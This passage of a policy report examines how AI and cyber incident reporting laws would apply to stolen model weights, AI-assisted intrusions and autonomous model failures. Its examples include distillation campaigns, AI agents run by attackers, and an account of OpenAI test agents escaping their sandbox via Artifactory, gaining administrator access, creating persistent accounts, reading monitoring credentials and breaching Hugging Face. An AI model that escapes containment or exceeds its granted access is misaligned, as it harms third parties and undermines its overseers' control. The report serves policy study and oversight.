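The code, however, suggests that the reporting duty also covers unreleased models. It requires signatories to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model is on the market. Their safety frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training is complete. These provisions would make little sense if regulators had no interest in unreleased models. But a voluntary code cannot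 extend the Act, so a developer could accept that the duty covers development before release and still argue that it begins only if the model eventually reaches the market.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a large initial training run, and everything the company later builds from it, as one model with a single lifecycle. If the stolen model in case A is an improved version of one already on sale in Europe, the two are arguably the same model, and Article 55 would apply. If it comes from a new training run, it is unclear whether Article 55 applies until the developer releases the model.

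It is also unclear when the Act covers models used internally. Its preamble suggests that a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into a product it sells. The preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot might not fit that exception. Regulators would have to decide how closely the internal work must be connected with the product for the Act to apply.

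In case C, this doubt adds to the problem of severity. The model carried out a cyberattack on another company, the kind of event that the code's five-day deadline covers, but the damage was small and the breach may not count as serious. Under the code, a pattern of near misses belongs in the report on a later serious incident, and a near miss can also require the developer to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives to the AI Office. But the first Model Report is not due until the developer places the model on the market, so an unreleased model may have no report to update.

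### Verdicts for the developer

None of these laws requires a report from the hospital supplier in case B or the server owner in case C, so the table covers only the developer.

| Law | Case A: stolen weights | Case B: AI-enabled intrusion | Case C: model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | No, as nobody is hurt | No | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |
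| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No, as nobody is hurt | No | As in California, and only if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois: SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | No, as nobody is hurt | No | As in California |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), without the code | Doubtful, as the theft may not be a listed harm and the model is unreleased | Only if the break-in leads to a listed harm | Probably not |
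| EU: Article 55(1)(c), for signatories of the code | Probably yes, within five days, if the Act covers the unreleased model | Yes, within five days, if the breach is serious | Doubtful, as the damage is small and the model is unreleased |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | No, as it covers only high-risk systems | No, unless a high-risk system is involved | No |

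## Cases of stolen or improperly accessed models

As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells only access to the model. How the reporting laws would apply to case A is therefore untested, and the best evidence comes from partly similar events.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The owner may not have noticed, a private American developer that did notice would have had no general duty to tell a cyber agency, and a confidential report would not have reached the public. RAND had a similar problem in 2024 when it listed ways of stealing weights and looked for proof that somebody had used each one in a real attack on a computer system. For a few advanced techniques that some states use, several experts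 said real attacks had happened but the evidence was not public. Those attacks may not have targeted AI companies, but a state that can keep other operations secret could presumably keep a theft of weights secret too.

The closest public cases involve several kinds of loss. A thief keeps stolen weights permanently, but someone with unauthorised access to a running model loses that access when the company running it closes the account. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, produces an imitation that is usually weaker than the original but completely under the imitator's control.

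Copying a model's weights is plainly a breach of confidentiality under cyber laws. Unauthorised access to the model is less clear, because the intruder may see only the model's answers. Distillation barely fits the laws' definitions, because the developer's servers process the imitator's queries in the same way as any paying customer's.

### Llama and Mistral: leaks by people allowed to hold the weights

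The leaked models RAND had in mind were Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had been giving Llama's weights to approved researchers when they appeared online in March 2023. Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024, which the company blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights leaked without anyone needing to break into the developer's network.

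A law like CIRCIA might not cover these leaks. Under CISA's draft rule, reporting depends on whether a covered entity suffered a loss in its own systems, and the developer could say that its systems were untouched. The researcher or customer whose copy leaked might be too small for the law to cover. Neither company could have hidden its leak from the authorities anyway, because anyone could download the files. The gap would matter more if a customer secretly passed a model to a competitor.

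Both leaks became public because somebody posted the weights for others to use. A thief who wanted an advantage over the developer would keep the copy private, so these cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In the best-known break-in at a frontier developer, a hacker took information about OpenAI's models but not the models themselves. They entered an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, which relays a New York Times report. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public did not find out until the newspaper reported the breach in July 2024.

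The executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government. Some employees, however, worried that a country such as China could steal the company's technology. Fortune (2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board about the company's security after the breach.

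On the published facts, no American reporting law required OpenAI to do more. It was not a publicly traded company, the hacker had taken no personal records, and CISA had not yet published a draft of its rule. India's 2022 directions were in force and list data leaks as reportable, but India is very unlikely to have expected a report about a staff forum in San Francisco.

The executives' first reason follows the logic of data breach laws. The second is harder to defend, because a company that calls the FBI only after linking a hack to a foreign state has to work out who the hacker is without the agency best placed to help.

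Under CISA's draft, a covered developer would probably have to report a similar intrusion today if the hacker took a meaningful amount of confidential information. The state AI laws would not require a report, because their provision on theft covers only weights.

Laws that mention only weights omit much of what makes a frontier developer valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can pass to a rival in a short conversation. Companies could not report every such loss, because they cannot know what a departing engineer remembers. They could more easily identify and report a break-in to the forum where engineers write down this knowledge.

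### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, periodically uploaded more than 500 confidential company files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to his original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). The Wire China reports that prosecutors later alleged he had taken 105 trade secrets, in documents totalling more than 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The material he took did not include a model's weights.

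Google nearly missed Ding's theft. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, and Ding said he was not planning to leave Google. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted the material, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, seeking investors for his own AI company.

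On 29 December 2023, Google received a tip that Ding had presented the company to investors in Beijing. Google's staff searched his network history only after the tip, and found the earlier uploads more than nineteen months after the first one. Google told the FBI within days, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024.

Google seems to have done this voluntarily. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, but victims do not have to report it. The only cyber law that might have applied was the SEC's rule on material incidents, which had come into force that month. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth about $1.75 trillion, so it could reasonably have decided that the loss of some designs was immaterial to its investors.

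CISA's draft would have been a better fit, because its examples include the exfiltration of sensitive data to an online storage account. Under the draft, reporting would also not have depended on whether the theft caused harm. A jury convicted Ding of the theft, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anybody else, or even opened them after uploading them. The theft would not have been reportable under a law that requires reports only once someone uses the stolen information, as the state AI laws effectively do for weights.

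The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Prosecutors had Ding's messages, his business plans and an eleven-day trial to prove this. OpenAI's executives presumably had far less evidence when they concluded that the person who hacked their company did not threaten national security.

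Ding received a prison sentence of a year minus a day in September and had to pay just over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That sum, which does not measure what the designs were worth to a competitor, is well below both the €500,000 that triggers a report under the EU's rules for digital providers and the roughly $700,000 that does so under China's. If a company counted only losses it could prove in court, it might not reach either threshold, and whether it had to report under the EU's rules would then depend on their separate trigger for trade secrets.

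In October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Using Claude Mythos without permission

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It gave about 40 companies access so they could strengthen their defences first. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026).

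One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The members also guessed where the model was located, helped by information from an earlier leak at another company (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). There is no sign that the group obtained the weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline, and it could use the model only while connected.

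Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond the contractor. Anthropic did not mention telling any authority in its statement. The wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the problem from journalists.

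Unauthorised access to a model like this can be serious even if the weights are not stolen. Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and a criminal could have used the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence, but he noted that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which makes it plausible that others misused it.

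California's SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not require a report because the group had used the model without accessing its weights and nobody was hurt. The SEC's rule did not apply either, because Anthropic had not yet gone public.

CISA's draft might have covered the incident, because it would require a report of any unauthorised access that comes through a compromised service provider, however small the loss. Anthropic could have argued that nobody had compromised the contractor, because one of the contractor's own workers had misused a genuine login, and that the group reached only the contractor's systems. But the answers of an unreleased model are arguably non-public information, and the access came through the kind of outside company that CISA was worried about.

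### Sixteen million questions to Claude

Developers routinely use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and said the three companies had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

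These numbers average roughly 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts, which revealed repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

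Anthropic shared technical details with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", and published a description of what happened. No reporting law clearly required it to do so. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, but its servers kept working and nobody copied data that the service was meant to withhold. Moonshot may be an exception, since Anthropic says it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A developer that hides these traces from customers could argue that they are trade secrets.

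The companies' conduct is also open to dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate over when standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used its announcement to argue for export controls on AI chips, so it had its own reasons to publicise the campaigns. Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, which would make distillation a security problem as well as a commercial one.

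Governments would therefore need a specific reporting rule to learn about distillation campaigns. The rule would have to distinguish these campaigns from heavy legitimate use, and only the developer can see the pattern of activity across thousands of accounts.

The table shows how CISA's draft rule and the EU's rules for digital providers would apply if each event happened again, assuming both bind the developer. The state AI laws would not require a report in any of these cases.

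| Event | CISA's draft | EU Regulation 2024/2690 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral: weights leak from an authorised holder | Probably not, as the developer's own systems are untouched | Arguable, as weights shared with many people may no longer be a trade secret |
| OpenAI: a hacker reads internal technical discussions | Probably yes, if the hacker takes a meaningful amount | Yes, if the hacker takes trade secrets |
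| Google: an employee copies designs | Probably yes | Yes, as trade secrets |
| Mythos: outsiders use a model through a contractor | Arguable | Doubtful, unless it exposes trade secrets or costs enough |
| Claude: competitors train on its answers | Probably not | Doubtful, except perhaps for hidden reasoning traces |

### Would a developer notice?

Reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows or suspects that something has happened. A developer has many possible routes of attack to watch. RAND identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might reach a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

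The large size of model weights helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that moving a lot of data quickly is easier to detect than moving a little at a time. An extremely slow leak may be worth too little to matter to either side, because the model might be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. Good monitoring can be useful even if it misses the slowest leaks, because it forces the thief to choose between speed and secrecy.

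Estimates from January 2026 suggest that a thief could compress model weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, cutting the time needed to send them out of a data centre from months to days. A developer that reviewed its network traffic once a month might then not discover the theft until it was complete.

Ding's case is an imperfect comparison, because 14,000 pages of documents take up a tiny fraction of the space of a frontier model, so a theft of weights should leave a much larger trace. But Google already logged employees' file transfers and compared their network connections with their door badge records. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge while he was in China, and when an alert did come, the investigator believed what Ding told him, a mistake that more monitoring would not have corrected.

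Outsiders also played a large part in the other discoveries. The Llama and Mistral leaks were publicly visible online, and journalists may have been the first to tell Anthropic about the Mythos group. Distillation is the clearest example of a developer finding the problem through its own monitoring, but that activity took place on servers Anthropic controlled, and the company could not monitor a stolen copy in the same way.

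Outsiders would be least able to help identify a stolen model if it was unreleased, because nobody outside the company would have used it. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the theft of these models is the main risk to American interests, because they are the most advanced. A hidden identifying mark in the weights could help the developer prove that a copy was its own, if it managed to examine one. That might settle whether an attacker had used the stolen model, a question that is decisive under the state AI laws, but only after the harm was done.

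Timely detection matters far more than the length of the deadline. If CISA's draft rule had applied to Google in 2023, a report filed 72 hours after the discovery on 29 December would have arrived on 1 January 2024, more than nineteen months after Ding's first upload. Under the EU's 24-hour deadline, it would have arrived two days earlier. If the investigator had been more sceptical on 8 December, it could have arrived three weeks earlier.

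## Intrusions that people carried out with AI

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft like the one in case A, but events like case B happen often enough that AI developers publish regular accounts of them. The victim of such an attack may well have to report it, but most of the evidence that AI was involved is on computers the victim never sees.

### Two campaigns that ran on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort money from its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than locking the victims' files, and demanded sums from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude read the stolen financial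 records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with "key partners". These indicators are traces that help others recognise the same attacker. Anthropic did not mention contacting the victims, though any that had received a ransom note already knew about the intrusion.

The victims' legal duties to report would have varied widely. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, which state breach laws cover. It also included export-controlled documents, and one victim was a defence contractor, so the Defense Department's 72-hour clause may have applied. A church that lost only its donor list might not have had to report anything. Each report would have described a single break-in, and the reports would have gone to several offices, whereas Anthropic could see that one operation was behind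 all the break-ins.

Anthropic also published a simulated ransom note in which the attacker threatens to notify regulators if the victim does not pay. That threat is much weaker against a victim that has already reported the breach.

The second campaign was espionage. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People decided when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take,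 making perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign, by Anthropic's count.

During the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the operation, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with unnamed authorities. It published a report on 13 November. Nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems, so no American cyber law required any of these steps, and the company decided for itself which victims to tell and how soon.

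### More attackers, and more ways of finding out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was seeing the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

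Some criminals reached even more organisations by attacking their suppliers. Anthropic suspects these criminals of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of the criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same attacker copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

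Anthropic found these cases because the attackers were using its service. In November 2026, two security companies found similar cases because the attackers had been careless. The first, Malbear Labs, was searching the internet for unprotected folders and found one with more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent at work. The agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). It ran on a DeepSeek model, and its human operator mostly checked on its progress.

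The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear did not say whether it had checked this with any victim, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. If the patient records were exposed and the victims are in the EU, the GDPR would probably require whoever controlled those records to report the breach. NIS2 might also require the telecom provider to report. Such reports are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has filed one.

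The other discovery was of a French-speaking operator with little technical skill, who spent nine days typing 1,801 plain-language orders to an AI agent. The agent attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The security company SOCRadar could reconstruct all this because the operator had left a server open to the internet, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026).

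Researchers at Cisco's Talos group also collected logs, from attackers' own machines, of the instructions the attackers had given to AI tools (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*). Such logs are unusually detailed, but they probably overrepresent amateurs, since competent spies are less likely to leave them where others can find them.

### What the victim and the developer each know

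| Fact | Organisation attacked | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| How the intruder got in | Usually, after an investigation | Often, from its logs |
| Whether data really left | Often | Mainly from the model's own account |
| Whether the attacker used AI, and which model | Seldom | Yes, if the model ran on its service |
| Who else the attacker targeted | Seldom | Often |
| Who holds the AI account | No | Yes, though the details may be false |

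A victim sees logins, commands and copied files, which look much the same whether a person or a model issued the commands. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, so there was little unusual software for a victim to find. Speed can be a clue, though not a conclusive one, because hackers have used fast automated scanners for decades. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could match.

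A well-equipped investigator can sometimes identify the AI tool an intruder used. In December 2026 Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet provider to an attack tool called CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The intruder reached subscriber records and planted malicious files on three servers within 13 minutes. Few victims have Microsoft's resources, though. Identifying the tool also does not necessarily identify the model, because the same attack software can often run on several models.

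The developer's knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. It also found that Claude frequently overstated its results to the spies, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. A count of victims based on Claude's messages would therefore be too high. The targeted organisations are best placed to confirm what happened on their networks.

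Sometimes no developer has useful logs. If the operator in the telecom attack was running a downloaded copy of the DeepSeek model, DeepSeek would have had no record of the attack. Logs can also be misleading when an attacker uses a stolen account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer's records would have linked that activity to the key's rightful owner, at least at first.

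Different companies can also see different parts of one operation. The Russian group compromised at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used their networks to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft published a description of this method in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic connected the method to an operation that used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting the stolen data.

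A government learns what the developer knows only if the developer chooses to share it, except under the EU's code of practice and perhaps India's directions.

### What the report forms ask

On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new form for incident reports that fall outside CIRCIA. The form has fewer duplicate questions and should help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mascellino reports that CISA expects better data to help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated.

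CISA's draft of the questions, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, begins with contact details and the victim's industry. The reporter then summarises the incident and chooses its type from a list: malware, human or technology error, hacking, social engineering, misuse of assets by insiders, or "other". Further questions cover harm to public health and safety, the parts of the network affected and the attacker's methods. None of these questions is about whether the attacker used AI, which model it was or who developed it. None of the remaining headings, such as indicators, vulnerabilities and attribution, mentions AI.

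A victim that knew about the AI could still mention it in the summary or under "other". Reporters can also describe the attacker's methods on the form using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The catalogue has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, so a victim might be able to record the use of AI there, but the entry does not identify a model.

The form is awkward for a developer to use. It includes questions about the "impacted entity" and about whether any third party filling it in, such as a law firm, has that entity's express permission to report. A developer that sees a customer attacking 17 organisations is neither a victim nor a victim's representative. It could phone or email CISA instead, but CISA might then find it harder to sort and count the information alongside other reports.

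CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that CIRCIA reports will have their own questions. The 2022 Act requires a victim to describe, where applicable, the weaknesses the attacker exploited and the methods used, and to give any identifying information about those believed responsible. CISA could ask about AI under these headings, but the Act does not specifically require it to.

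NIS2 also does not require a victim to say whether the attacker used AI. In the early warning, the victim must indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The fuller notification adds an assessment of the incident's severity and impact, with technical indicators where available. The final report covers the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. National authorities can design forms around these requirements. The European form that includes questions about the model is the Commission's template under the AI Act, which developers complete rather than victims.

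CISA could easily add a question to its form. When it consulted on the form in late 2024, one commenter requested a question about how well prepared the victim had been, and CISA agreed to add one. None of the three comments CISA summarised concerned AI, but the campaigns described above had not happened yet.

In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, CISA expects 26,000 organisations to report each year and assumes four minutes of preparation for every minute spent on questions about the incident. On those assumptions, a question about AI that takes one minute to answer would add about 2,200 hours of work a year, an increase of roughly 1%.

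### Is it enough to report the break-in?

There is a good argument that existing law already does what it should. A hospital whose records are stolen has the same duty to report whether or not the thief used AI, and in either case it needs the same help and its patients need the same warning. Treating these cases alike also means legislators don't have to define how much AI involvement counts. That would be difficult, since a criminal might use a model to run an entire intrusion or only to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

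The most useful facts for other potential victims may be about software flaws rather than AI. The telecom attacker got in through a flaw in Cisco software that Cisco fixed in August 2026, and the insurer was using an unpatched program with a flaw that had been publicly catalogued in 2023. A victim can report such flaws without knowing who or what exploited them, and other organisations can then fix the same flaws in their own systems.

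This argument is convincing about helping individual victims, but less so about finding patterns, which is one of the main reasons governments collect reports. Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable clue to who is behind it. One unskilled person with an AI agent attacked more than 50 European targets in nine days. An analyst who had only the victims' reports might attribute those attacks to an organised group.

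Speed is another reason to want the developer's information. The attacker who copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts took about 34 hours. CISA's draft would give a covered victim 72 hours to report, so the attacker could finish well before the first report was due. A developer that spotted the activity could close the attacker's account and warn the other targets while the attack was under way.

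Victims' reports also cannot show whether attacks using AI are becoming more common or which models attackers prefer. Developers have some of this information. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. But the study covers only the accounts that one company caught. Bans might rise because detection improved, or fall because attackers moved to another company's model. Governments would need comparable figures from several developers to distinguish these effects from a change in the number of attacks.

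American companies currently share such information voluntarily, partly under a 2015 law that protects them from some legal liability. In November 2026, three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew the law before its scheduled expiry the following month (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the law lapses, a developer that shares evidence of a customer's attacks will have less protection.

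Adding a question about AI to the victim's form would be worth the small effort, but many victims would know only enough to answer "unknown", and some would guess. Requiring developers to report would produce much better information about models that run on their own services. However, developers would have to tell officials what customers had typed, and the requirement would need a threshold, because many of the 832 banned accounts may never have led to a break-in. A duty limited to serious campaigns would have required little more of Anthropic in September 2025, since it contacted authorities anyway, but it would matter more for a developer that preferred to close the accounts without telling anyone.

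## Incidents in which models acted on their own

Several events in 2026 resembled case C, in which a model leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is by far the best documented, because both companies and a team of outside researchers published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, but let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents found flaws in Artifactory, used them to reach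 the internet and looked for material that would help them pass the test.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

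| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, OpenAI discovers that agents had gained administrator control of it, and takes it offline |
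| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production servers, take credentials and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
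| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

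### What Hugging Face owed as the victim

American law required little of Hugging Face. CIRCIA was not in force, the company had no publicly traded shares, and state breach laws would have applied only if the agents had obtained certain personal records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the company nevertheless contacted the FBI, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

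European law may have required more. Hugging Face stores customers' files and runs their software, so it could be a cloud provider under NIS2. If it is, the agents probably triggered the reporting requirement for stolen trade secrets when they copied private source code. The intrusion also looked malicious and gave the agents administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, and that access could have caused severe disruption.

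Whether the GDPR required a report depends on what data the agents accessed. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. By 27 July it had narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets related to cyber tests, plus operational metadata, according to the security company Rescana (2026). If that metadata identified users, Hugging Face may have had to notify a regulator.

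Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it was reasonably certain of the intrusion by Monday, NIS2 would have required an early warning by Tuesday and a fuller notification by Thursday, the day it told the public. Its disclosure does not mention a report to any European authority.

A report that week could have explained the method of the attack but not its source. Hugging Face had recovered more than 17,000 recorded actions and could tell that an AI agent had carried them out, which is more than most victims can do, but it did not know which model the agent used. Safeguards on commercial models also blocked its investigators from submitting the attacker's commands for analysis, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A victim without a suitable model of its own might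 struggle to produce a detailed report within 72 hours.

Hugging Face did have a clue to the source, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service had appeared in its investigation. If OpenAI had already reported the compromise of Artifactory to an agency, that agency might have made the connection sooner. CISA hopes a central collection of reports will reveal such links, but finding them requires both companies to report.

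The agents also affected people who were harder to identify. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had used passwords or keys already exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its own platform was secure, so the victim was the customer. A small customer like this might be outside every cyber law and might never notice the intrusion, so it has to rely on the developer to tell it.

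### What OpenAI owed for its own network

OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. On 19 July they read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

No American cyber law in force required OpenAI to report this incident. CISA's draft rule would have applied only if the agents had acted "without lawful authority", which is debatable when a company chooses to run the agents on its own computers. OpenAI had also given them a shared password for Artifactory, and they did not need to exploit a software flaw to start leaving messages there.

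However, the agents then exploited a flaw to obtain administrator credentials and created accounts that would let them return. OpenAI's staff treated this as a security incident and described one of the accounts as unauthorised, so it would be hard to argue that the agents had permission. CISA would typically count persistent access to a network as a substantial loss of confidentiality, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, and would almost certainly have had to after the wider compromise on 19 July.

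If the draft had been in force and the 72 hours had started when OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so CISA would have known more than two days earlier that OpenAI's agents were breaking out of their limits. But CISA would have had no particular reason to warn Hugging Face, and OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. The report might have been most useful in prompting someone outside OpenAI to ask whether the tests should continue.

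The alert on 27 June probably would not have started the reporting deadline running. The agents had controlled Artifactory for about a day, but the staff who responded did not know that. They knew only that agents were scanning the network and using Artifactory to send messages, which is not enough for a reasonable belief that a substantial incident has happened. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. A company could therefore claim not to have known about an incident because the staff who saw the signs were not responsible for deciding whether to report it.

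NIS2 may be the only cyber law in force that required OpenAI to report the compromise of its network. If the company counts as a cloud provider, it must report an incident that directly costs it more than €500,000. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other outside experts and rebuilt a compromised cluster of computers, which could easily have cost that much. The EU's rule on repeated incidents might also apply, because agents got past the limits on Artifactory in May, June and July. OpenAI could argue that the incidents had no common root cause because the agents used different flaws each time, but a regulator might reply that the agents were the root cause.

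### The state AI laws, one category at a time

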